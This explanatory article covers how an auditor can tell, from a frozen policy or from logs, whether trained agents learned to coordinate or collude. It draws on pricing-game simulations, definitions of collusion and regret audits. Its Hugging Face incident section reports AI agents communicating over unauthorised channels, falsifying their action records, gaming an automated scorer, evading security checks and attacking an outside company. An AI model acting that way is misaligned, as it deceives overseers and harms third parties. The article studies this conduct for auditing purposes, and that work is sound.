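# How to establish after training whether a neural network learned a coordinating strategy

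## Background: a trained network, a missing record and a pricing game

A neural network that trains alongside other agents can learn to coordinate with them even if nobody asked for it. A competition authority looking into pricing software, a company that has bought a model, or an investigator after an incident may later need to find out whether this happened. They would naturally look first at the training history. The task is harder when that history is gone and the auditor has only the finished network.

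### How an agent comes to hold a policy

A policy is a rule that maps each situation an agent can meet to an action. A neural network stores the rule in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Simpler systems store it in a table. In neither case does a person write the rule. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights or the table so that actions with good results become more frequent. The agent sometimes acts at random, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. A frozen policy is the rule that remains when both learning and random exploration are switched off. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) caution in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that some deployed systems keep learning, so a frozen policy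 is only a snapshot of them.

In co-training, two or more agents learn at the same time by playing one another. The best action for each agent depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing in response. A single agent learning in a fixed environment is guaranteed, under known conditions, to arrive at the best policy, but that guarantee does not hold when several agents learn together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out that there is no guarantee in advance that such agents will settle on a stable policy, or that the policy will be optimal if they do, so both have to be checked after training.

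Two pricing programs can arrive at a joint outcome that nobody instructed them to reach. Suppose each program's objective includes only its own firm's profit. While both are still experimenting, they happen to charge a high price in the same period. Both earn well, so both raise their estimate of what a high price is worth in that situation. If later experiments with undercutting turn out badly, or are too rare to change those estimates, both programs keep charging the high price.

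### The record and how it goes missing

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines a "training transcript" with three parts: the training data in the order it was used, all the settings needed to repeat the run, including random seeds, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during large runs. A useful record for a co-trained agent also needs the rewards, the logs of play and the partners themselves, preferably with their own checkpoints, because much of what the agent learned from was its partners' moves. An auditor with this record could see when a pattern first appeared, against which partners, and what the agent was earning at the time.

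Sometimes nobody kept the record of a training run, and it can't be recreated. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, whose build logs a developer can in principle regenerate by building the program again. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because small differences in scheduling and rounding compound over millions of steps. An earlier paper on verifying training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), called the final weights a "nearly-deterministic result" of settings, seed and data, but even small differences matter to someone who wants to confirm a training history by rerunning it. They matter less in small simulations such as those in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, for which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) published the seeds, scripts and finished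 tables.

In other cases the record exists, but its owner withholds it. Calvano and colleagues note that firms typically do not disclose details of their pricing software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers of large models often let outsiders only send queries, at the developer's discretion, and that access to training data and source code remains highly limited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes auditors with broader access, who may see the weights, the source code and the training procedure, but typically not the training data.

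Models may also come from third parties through public registries such as the Hugging Face Hub, where anyone can download a checkpoint and modify it. Users may fine-tune a checkpoint (train it a little more on new data), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate its outputs) or merge it with others by averaging their weights, which gives the merged model several training histories. A cryptographic hash can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not how the file was produced.

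Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the kinds of evidence about an AI system by how quickly they decay. They find that training data and lineage last longest and are often the most informative about where a behaviour came from, but are also often the hardest to reach because they usually stay with the original developer.

### Three levels of access

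An auditor without the record may still have logs of behaviour, the right to query the frozen policy, or the weights.

Logs are the weakest of these. In a market they are a list of prices and dates, which shows what the agent did in the situations that arose but not what it would have done in others. Logs may also be missing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the main difficulty with a deployed model's records is often whether anyone turned logging on.

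With the right to query the policy, an auditor can give it a situation that never occurred in the market and see what action it takes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as the minimum an audit should have, partly on the ground that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee depends on the auditor querying the same version that ran in the market. A provider can update or withdraw a model between an incident and the inquiry, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that an outside investigator usually cannot verify that the version being queried is the one involved in the incident. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it.

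An auditor who has the weights can query the network, inspect its activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output), and train it further to see how it changes. Compared with querying alone, this adds little for a small lookup table beyond the margins by which one action beat another, but it may add a lot for a large network, which has far more possible situations than anyone could query.

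The literature defines these levels of access in slightly different ways. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means querying the model, white-box access means having the weights and anything that can be computed from them, and a separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, documentation and internal test results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data in white-box access. The earlier division suits this problem better because it allows for an auditor who has all of a network's weights but knows nothing about how it was trained.

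### The pricing game

Most of the exact results on this question come from one small simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues built. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, each choosing from the same 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. A unit costs each firm 1 to make. If one firm charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the firm's share of the potential customers is

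share = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. A firm's profit for the period is (p − 1) times its share. Cutting the price wins customers from the rival and from the group that would have bought nothing, at the expense of a thinner margin on every sale.

Each firm leaves its pricing to a program that remembers one period. The situation it faces, its state, is the pair of prices from last time, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The program learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price, 3,375 cells in all, and each cell holds a running estimate of the total profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that state. Profit one period away counts for 95% of profit today. After each period the program revises exactly one cell,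 the one it has just used:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best entry in the row of the new state)

If the cell holds 6.0, the profit is 0.32 and the best entry in the next row is 6.2, the cell's value changes to about 6.03. The program's policy is to charge, in each row, the price with the highest entry.

Early on, the programs pick prices at random instead of using their tables. The chance of a random choice falls steadily, reaching about 2% after a million periods in the paper's main experiment. Calvano and colleagues treated a run as finished once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. They ran the experiment 1,000 times. The programs could not send each other messages, had no prior knowledge of the market, and were not told to cooperate.

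### Two benchmarks and an index

To judge the resulting prices one needs to know what competition and monopoly would look like. A best response is the policy that earns an agent most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by changing its own alone. When the two firms meet only once, there is one equilibrium price, about 1.473, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.925. Two conditions, in which *s* is each firm's share at the price in question, give these figures:

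Nash price = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), with s ≈ 0.471

Monopoly price = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), with s ≈ 0.365

The second line differs from the first only by the 2. A competing firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, but a monopolist keeps those customers.

When the game is repeated indefinitely, prices above 1.473 can also form a Nash equilibrium, provided the policies respond to an undercut in a way that makes it unprofitable. One can compute whether a given pair of policies has this property. With the rival's policy fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem with 225 states, and standard methods find the best response exactly.

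The Collusion Index places an outcome on a scale where 0 is the one-period Nash outcome and 1 is monopoly. Researchers compute it in two ways. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who reran the game with 1,024 pairs of agents, use prices. Their agents ended up charging about 1.775 on average, which gives

(1.775 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473) ≈ 0.67

Calvano and colleagues use profits instead of prices, and an earlier version of their paper, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, gives the same formula. This changes the score because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out towards the monopoly price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn, who also use profits, find that a price exactly halfway between the benchmarks scores 0.70. If both firms charge 1.775 in every period, the demand formula above gives a profit index of about 0.87. A price index of 0.67 in one paper and a profit index of 0.85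 in another may therefore come from much the same market.

That 0.85 is the average profit index in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90, and prices were almost always above the Nash level but rarely as high as monopoly. The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. It fell to 0.16 when the programs gave next period's profit a weight of 35% instead of 95%, and up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from the Nash price falling between two of the 15 permitted prices. The same learning method can therefore produce nearly competitive prices. The index also varies between replications. Eschenbaum and Meylahn, who stopped training after a fixed million periods and used a slightly different set of prices, obtained an average of 0.65.

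This setting is much simpler than one involving a large neural network. The programs are tables, and the market has two sellers and no random changes. Learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods, which would mean years if a period lasted a few minutes. The price-based index can still be used with larger models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies it, with the same monopoly benchmark of 1.925, to pricing agents built on large language models.

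The index cannot explain why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues say that high prices alone do not prove collusion. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning algorithms restricted their output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and could not respond to a rival's move. Those algorithms may have learned badly. The agents in the pricing game do have a memory, and they react when an experimenter forces one of them to cut its price, but most of the extra profit disappears when agents from different runs play each other. Prices clearly settled near 1.775, but it is much less clear whether either agent learned a strategy of keeping them there.

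## What counts as a coordinating strategy, and when it is collusion

A coordinating strategy is a policy whose actions depend on what other agents do, or on what training has led the agent to expect of them, in a way that sustains a joint outcome. Two agents that both keep charging 1.775 may be following such a strategy, but other policies can produce the same prices. Telling the difference requires knowing what each agent would have done if the other had behaved differently.

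### Four patterns that look alike

| Pattern | Example | If only the other agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same action for the same outside reason | Wholesale petrol becomes dearer overnight. Two stations raise their prices in the morning. | Nothing happens. Either station would have raised its price alone. |
| Correlated errors from shared training | Two shops use copies of one model, which learned from bad data that customers ignore prices. Both overcharge. | Nothing happens. Each copy goes on overcharging even after a rival cuts its price. |
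| A convention of one group | Two agents trained together take turns at the higher price. One goes first in even periods, the other in odd ones. | A partner with a different habit breaks the pattern, and both earn less. |
| A strategy that depends on others' behaviour | An agent charges 1.8 if its rival did so last time. After an undercut it charges 1.5 until the rival returns to 1.8. | The agent changes its own price in response. |

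We can write a policy as a rule with two inputs, action = π(c, h), where c is outside conditions such as costs and h is what the other agents have done. For the petrol stations and the miscalibrated shops, changing h while holding c fixed does not change the action. The memoryless algorithms in Waltman and Kaymak's simulation, which chose how much to produce, had no h, so they could not have been responding to a rival's last move when they restricted their output.

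A reaction to h counts as coordination only if it helps maintain the joint outcome. Sensitivity to h alone is not enough, because an agent that always undercuts its rival by one step also reacts to every move, and it drives prices down.

Conventions are difficult cases because the action may not vary with the recent history h. A driver keeps left even on an empty road, but keeping left is the best policy only because other drivers do it, and the driver's policy came to depend on theirs during learning. An auditor who varied only h and watched one agent's responses would miss this dependence. Detecting it requires changing the partner. A policy can also belong in two rows of the table. For example, a scheme for punishing undercuts may work only against the training partner, because no other agent responds to the punishment by raising its price again. Copies of one network also complicate classification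 because each matches the other's choices without reacting to them.

### Four definitions of collusion

Developers often want coordination and train for it. Collusion is supposed to be the bad kind, and people have distinguished it from other coordination in at least four ways.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, defines collusion as "undesirable cooperation". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses almost the same wording, and notes that the report lists collusion with miscoordination and conflict as a core way multi-agent systems fail. The definition's main strength is its breadth. It includes a price cartel, a hidden message between two language models and a monitor that covers up for the model it is supposed to watch, and it requires no particular mechanism or state of mind. But under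 this definition, whether a strategy is collusion can depend on facts outside the programs. Suppose one firm owns both products in the pricing game and runs both programs. It may set whatever prices it likes. If it then sells one product and its program to a competitor, the same two tables become collusion, although nothing in them has changed.

In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues tried to define collusion without relying on anyone's disapproval. Their formal definition covers stochastic games, in which the situation changes partly by chance. On their approach, a group colludes when it gains at a victim's expense, so collusion can be calculated from payoffs. The difficulty is choosing the victim. If a trusted model catches an untrusted one attempting sabotage and alerts a human, who shuts it down, the monitor and the human have cooperated at the untrusted model's expense. Few people would call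 that collusion, but excluding it requires deciding whose losses count, and that decision again depends on what people disapprove of.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, offer a version that an auditor can apply to language-model agents working on a shared task. Let F be the score that the designers want the whole system to maximise. A coalition S of two or more agents is "Δ-collusive" if

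F(x\*) − F(x_S together with x_rest) ≥ Δ, for some Δ > 0

where x_S is what the coalition chose, x_rest is a baseline for what everyone else does, and x\* is the best joint choice. Since nobody usually knows the best choice, the result of an ordinary run without collusion stands in for it. If an ordinary run scores 100 and the coalition's choices bring the score down to 92, the coalition is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 8.

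This definition usefully measures actions. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that colluded "on paper", planning it in their messages but then often choosing actions that did not carry it out. But two agents that independently make the same mistake also lower the score, and they would count as colluding under the inequality alone. Nakamura and colleagues allow an auditor to replace F with another measure, such as the coalition's own advantage, which would help here. The definition also requires a shared objective, which competing firms don't have. Somebody would have to supply one, for instance by deciding that the market should maximise consumers' gains.

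Their experiments also show how small the difference between coordination and collusion can be. They gave pairs of agents a private channel but no hidden goal, and report that most of the nineteen models they tested had some propensity to collude. In one message they print from such a channel, an agent claims the task that suits it best and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which would be considered polite between coworkers.

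In the dictionary sense, collusion is a secret agreement. Defenders of this definition can say that it depends on what agents do, not on whether anyone approves, since agents that would readily tell an outsider what they are doing are merely cooperating. The definition works well for the monitor, which colludes if it quietly covers for the untrusted model but not if it openly reports it. Secrecy also matters in practice, because as long as people can stop an AI system they catch misbehaving, the most dangerous coordination will usually have to be secret.

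Much of what economists and regulators call collusion involves neither secrecy nor agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves without communicating directly. They also recount a case in which container-shipping companies signalled future price increases through public announcements until the European Commission made them stop. The agents in the pricing game could not exchange messages, and their prices were visible. Conversely, two inspectors who privately agree on the date of a surprise visit have a secret agreement but are not colluding in any sense that matters.

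Economists working in the tradition of James Friedman and Dilip Abreu look for a punishment scheme: firms collude when they hold a profitable joint outcome in place with strategies that make leaving it unprofitable. In Friedman's version, from 1971, any departure sends everyone back to the one-period Nash equilibrium for good. Let C be the profit per period from cooperating, D the profit in the one period of cheating, N the Nash profit and δ the weight on profit one period ahead. The threat works if

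C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

At the monopoly price in the pricing game, C is about 0.337 and N about 0.223. The best undercut, to a price of about 1.66, earns 0.412 once. The threat therefore deters undercutting if δ is at least roughly 0.4, and the programs use δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.35, the threat can no longer sustain the monopoly price, but it can still sustain lower ones. An agent needs only one period of memory to carry out the threat, because it charges the high price if both firms did so last time and the Nash price otherwise. Abreu showed in the 1980s that firms can do better with short, severe punishments followed by a return to cooperation, provided that any firm that refuses to take part in a punishment is itself punished.

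This definition explains why a high price lasts, without requiring messages or intent. Idowu and colleagues treat credible punishment more cautiously, as one of several conditions for stable collusion. The hardest case for the definition is a pair of policies that keep prices high without punishing anyone, perhaps because neither agent learned that undercutting is profitable. The definition excludes them, yet customers lose as much as they would to a cartel. It also includes arrangements that everyone welcomes, such as two programs on a shared server that each slow the other down whenever it takes more than its fair share of memory.

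### What an audit of a policy could confirm

An auditor who can query a frozen policy gets a list of situations and the policy's responses. A punishment scheme can appear in this list, and for small tables the best-response calculation shows whether deviating would have been profitable. In a large network, the auditor can check this only for the situations they tried. The auditor can also compute a loss of the kind Nakamura and colleagues define, once someone has supplied the objective and the baseline.

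The responses may establish the cooperation in "undesirable cooperation", but whether it is undesirable depends on a law, a contract or an instruction outside the policy. Even if the petrol stations' owners read every weight in their pricing software, they could still need legal advice on whether its cooperation was lawful.

Secrecy is the hardest element of collusion to establish. A pricing table doesn't record who knows about an arrangement or who agreed to it. An auditor can learn somewhat more from a language-model agent, because its actions include what it tells people. The auditor can put the agent in a situation where a supervisor asks about its dealings with another agent, and see whether it answers truthfully. This would reveal a tendency to conceal, but not an agreement or the reason for concealing it. When a language model can hide messages, Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly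 impossible to prove whether it intended to coordinate or reached a rewarding state by chance.

It makes sense to establish that there was coordination before debating whether to call it collusion. On this approach, collusion is coordination that the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) or a third party has reason to forbid. An audit can confirm the coordination, but not whether anyone has reason to forbid it.

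### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents cooperated without permission, and investigators read much of what they wrote while doing it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, on tens of thousands of agents, each a separate instance of a language model with its own task. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave notes for one another on a shared internal server, and the notes grew into a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs the public model registry.

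METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and an investigator from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so other AI agents did most of the reading, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. One of them described a plainly deceptive act without calling it deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the act.

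About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated. The investigators had an exceptionally detailed log, but because they could not query the model, they could not test what one of these agents would have done without the board.

Even so, the log contains plausible examples of all four patterns:

- Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes because the main list of messages had become too long. METR takes this for a parallel invention with a common cause.
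- The agents worried that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions, but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR suspects that this odd gap came from training, though it isn't sure.
- Messages began with "zz", which put them at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. A newcomer could pick up the convention by reading the board.
- One agent asked the others whether it might email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea, and the first wrote in its reasoning that it would not send the email.

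The veto is the clearest evidence of a strategy that depends on others. Over 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack, but this is weaker evidence because most of them were the same model with the same kind of problem.

Many of the agents' tasks had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions so that they could cheat. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, METR's classifier tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their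 peers. The tags overlap and METR had no time to check them carefully, so the gap between 97 and 89 is weak evidence for its conclusion. METR also estimated each agent's primary motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% of agents and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

### Was it secret, and was it collusion?

Before METR had published anything, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) described the agents as "colluding". That word fits METR's findings better than "secret" does. In its searches, METR found only rare and weak reasoning about escaping human detection. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

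However, the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, and some attached misleading descriptions to malicious files. An agent considered alerting a human or reporting outside the group in three to six transcripts, but none did. An agent that tries to alter its records might also be expected to try to hide the board, since the board repeated much of what was in those records.

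But wherever the agents explained why they were falsifying records, they were targeting the automated scorer. Failing to report something is also different from hiding it, particularly if nobody has told the agents what to report. OpenAI's responders noticed an earlier board on 27 June and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the channels "unauthorized", which is more accurate than "secret". However, METR warns that its searches could have missed stronger examples, and that the model doing the searching had taken part in the incident.

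This was therefore probably not collusion by the dictionary definition. The agents made many agreements, with assignments, deadlines and promises, but kept little secret from people. The punishment definition fits no better. METR found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to watch over another's files in return for the same service, but these were a very small minority. It noticed no free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing. Others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their word, but METR describes them using persuasion, with no scheme of penalties.

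Whether the incident counts as collusion under the formal definitions depends on the objective. The agents had separate tasks, so they had no joint score to fall short of, but they clearly fell short if the objective includes leaving other companies' systems alone. A definition that requires every member of the group to gain doesn't fit the volunteers who gave up their own runs. Only "undesirable cooperation" covers the incident without adjustment, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted it. A test for punishment schemes, the most exact tool available for pricing agents, could have classified these agents as harmless.

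### What in training produced the cooperation

METR could not say whether training had reinforced the behaviour, because that question was outside the terms it had agreed with OpenAI. One researcher told METR's team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests from the board as instructions, but METR did not investigate this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

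OpenAI could investigate further because it still had the training records. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It searched old chains of thought and found that, in rare cases, agents had also learned to use improvised channels when that tool was switched off. In one training run on 12 May 2026, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking whether anyone else had it, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious violations, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

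OpenAI believes that agents learned from the official tool that collaborating helps, and that the behaviour began when they generalised this to other means of collaborating. The timing and the rising curve fit this explanation but don't rule out others. A comparison run trained without the tool would test it more directly. METR did not check OpenAI's account.

On 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared server with a fresh copy, which it says erased every message. Within two days agents had set up two new message boards, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know of the first. They could not have learned to do this from old messages, so the habit came from the model's training, the predicament the agents shared, or both. The log alone is not enough to tell which.

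## What outcomes and logs can show

Most inquiries into a market start from a log, because the firms or the platform usually have one already. The log lists each agent's actions and earnings. Some logs also contain the probabilities with which a program chose its prices, or a language model's messages and written reasoning. An auditor can do more with these logs.

Logs are the weakest form of access, but unlike tests, they show how a program behaved in the situations that actually arose. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) points out that a regulator can test only a small fraction of a pricing program's possible inputs, and that a program can behave well under test and differently in use, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. The paper's audit uses only the log of the seller under investigation, without source code or knowledge of how the other sellers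 set their prices.

### Calibrated regret

The audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned under the best rule for replacing the prices it charged. A rule might change every price of 1.9 to 1.7 and leave the others alone. To find the best rule, the auditor applies candidate rules to the whole log, holding the rivals' prices and the customers' preferences fixed.

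Hartline and colleagues treat low regret as evidence of non-collusion because colluding sellers each charge more than is in their own interest, given the others' prices. A seller with low regret has done roughly the best it could against the prices it faced. Sellers with low regret can still move their prices together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays. If every seller's regret shrinks towards zero, their joint prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game, where a seller that knows which price it is about to charge has no reason to switch to another.

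For a seller with unit cost c, the average regret over T periods is

regret = (1/T) × Σ_p max_q Σ_t π_t(p) × [(q − c) × x_t(q) − (p − c) × x_t(p)]

where π_t(p) is the probability that the seller charges p in period t, and x_t(p) is the share of customers who would buy from it at that price. For each price p, we find the best replacement q and then add up the gains.

Suppose a seller in the pricing game can charge only 1.5, 1.7 or 1.9, and its rival charges 1.9 in every period. The seller's program picks 1.9 with a probability of 90% and each of the other prices with a probability of 5%. At a unit cost of 1, the game's demand formula gives these figures:

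| Price | Share of customers | Profit | Gain from best replacement | Probability | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.748 | 0.374 | 0.026 (switch to 1.7) | 5% | 0.001 |
| 1.7 | 0.571 | 0.400 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.063 (switch to 1.7) | 90% | 0.057 |

The seller's regret is 0.058 per period, about 17% of its earnings, and nearly all of that regret comes from not undercutting its rival.

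A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's earnings with the most it could have earned by charging a single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can avoid detection by this measure. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 face buyers who value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The second seller always charges 0.66, although its competitive price is about 0.55. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.1780 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.1773 it would get from the best single price, so its external regret is not positive. Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each of the two prices, and it is positive because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

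The problem doesn't depend on private information about buyers. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which neither seller has such information, and one seller leads the other's learning algorithm, which is of a common type, to set high prices for a fixed fraction of all periods. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet the external regret of both vanishes. The paper also cites a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which a seller has vanishing calibrated regret but charges high prices because its rival manipulates it. The rival would fail the audit, but only if it were audited too.

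### Estimating what other prices would have earned

A log records how many customers bought at the price the seller charged, but not how many would have bought at other prices. The auditor estimates this from the probabilities π_t(p). If a program had a 5% chance of charging 1.7 and did so, the auditor divides the observed demand by 0.05. With 57.1% of customers buying, the estimated demand for that period is about 11.4 at 1.7 and zero at the other two prices. These estimates are meaningless for a single period, but they are right on average. The estimate for 1.7 is 11.4 with 5% probability and zero otherwise, which averages to 0.571.

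The method requires the program to have had some chance of charging every price in every period. If a price has probability zero, it never appears in the log, and its estimated demand stays at zero however profitable it would have been. Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest modifying programs that don't experiment enough so that they choose a price completely at random in a small share of periods. In the three-price example, guaranteeing each price a 5% chance would require random pricing in 15% of periods.

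A regulator could require sellers in advance to include random choices, but an investigator can't add them to an existing log. This limit matters for the frozen policies in the pricing game, which charge exactly one price in each state.

The 2025 paper relaxes the requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never used. Demand can't rise when the price rises, so demand at an unused price is at most the demand at the next lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The seller's pessimistic regret is the highest regret compatible with these limits, and the seller passes if it is low.

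Suppose the seller in our example charges 1.9 in 95% of periods and 1.5 in the rest, so it never charges 1.7. Its true regret is about 0.061, but the auditor must allow that demand at 1.7 could be as high as the 0.748 observed at 1.5, which raises pessimistic regret to 0.185. This assumption can also count against an innocent seller. A seller that always charges 1.7 has no regret, because 1.7 is the best response to a rival at 1.9. Its pessimistic regret is still 0.114, because its log doesn't rule out that the same customers would have paid 1.9.

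Hartline and colleagues accept this asymmetry. They prove that no audit can estimate regret accurately from every possible log, so they guarantee only that the estimate will not be too low, and leave it to sellers to provide enough information to clear themselves. They also show that if a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can replace missing records of its probabilities with the frequency of each price within a stretch of periods. A policy that drops its price from 1.9 to 1.5 as soon as its rival undercuts it changes too quickly for this method, and this is the kind of policy we most want to identify.

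### When the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs

Regret depends on the seller's unit cost, which a regulator may know only within a range. In that case, the audit uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. In the three-price example, assuming a cost of 1.32 instead of 1 makes 1.9 the best response to a rival charging 1.9 and lowers the seller's regret from 0.058 to 0.004. A regulator who can't rule out a cost of 1.32 can't distinguish this seller from a competitive one with higher costs.

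Hartline and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms can benefit from this without anyone lying about costs. They ran 100 simulations in which two Q-learning programs, again with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, chose among 19 prices for a million periods. The programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium. For the first seller, estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails the audit if the regulator knows its cost, but passes if the regulator thinks its cost could be 0.3. The researchers recommend that the regulator first investigate the market to narrow the range of possible costs, although the audit was supposed to reduce the need for such investigation.

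### How much data the audit needs

The estimates are noisy because they divide by small probabilities, so the audit adds a margin of error. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus the margin is at most 2r, where r is the level of regret the regulator tolerates. When the minimum probability is the same in every period, the margin simplifies to

margin = k × p_max × (1/π_min + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

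where k is the number of prices, p_max the highest price, π_min the smallest probability of any price, and α the permitted error rate.

For the three-price seller, with r = 0.025 and α = 5%, the margin alone exceeds 2r until T reaches about 67 million periods, which takes 128 years at one price a minute. Until then, even a seller with no regret would fail. In the simulation with 19 prices, where the programs experimented in 1% of periods, the margin after a million periods would be roughly 150, compared with a regret of 0.012. The simulation therefore shows what happens to the regret estimate, but its logs would not have been enough for any seller to pass the test formally.

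The formula is conservative, and a sharper analysis might lower these numbers a lot. Hartline and colleagues list finding such an analysis as an open problem, and consider the audit best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. In Banerjee's calibration exercise, a learner that was designed not to collude and priced near the Nash level still failed to gain certification at the sample sizes tested, so failing an audit of this kind may mean only that the log is too short.

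### What a failed audit says about strategy

Even with unlimited data and known costs, high regret doesn't show that a seller learned a coordinating strategy. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores how the rival would respond to an undercut. Two sellers whose logs contain the same prices and sales have the same regret, even if one stays at 1.9 because it has learned that its rival punishes undercuts and the other stays there because it never discovered that 1.7 would earn more.

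Policy regret includes the rival's reaction in the calculation. It would separate these two sellers, since the first would lose by undercutting. But the first seller would then appear not to be colluding, even though there is a stronger case that it is colluding than that the second is. Hartline and colleagues reject policy regret for this reason. They regard every equilibrium that rests on threats as collusive, and they see no good business reason for using a program that fails to optimise, so they accept a test that both sellers fail. That position is sensible for a regulator who wants lower prices, but it doesn't establish what either program learned.

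The programs in the 19-price simulation had high regret but no strategy that responded to the other agent. Like the algorithms in Waltman and Kaymak's simulation, they had no memory of their rival's moves, so they could not have been punishing each other. Hartline and colleagues attribute the high prices to inaccurate estimates.

A passed audit is similarly limited, because it covers only one run of the program. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, and they argue that it should, since no method can recover the unused algorithm from the log. But the unused algorithm matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the same software again, because the next run could select it.

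### Collusion that leaves each agent's prices unchanged

The simplest way to screen a log is to compare one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark, as the Collusion Index does. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) proves that a test of this kind cannot detect a certain form of collusion, however much data the auditor collects.

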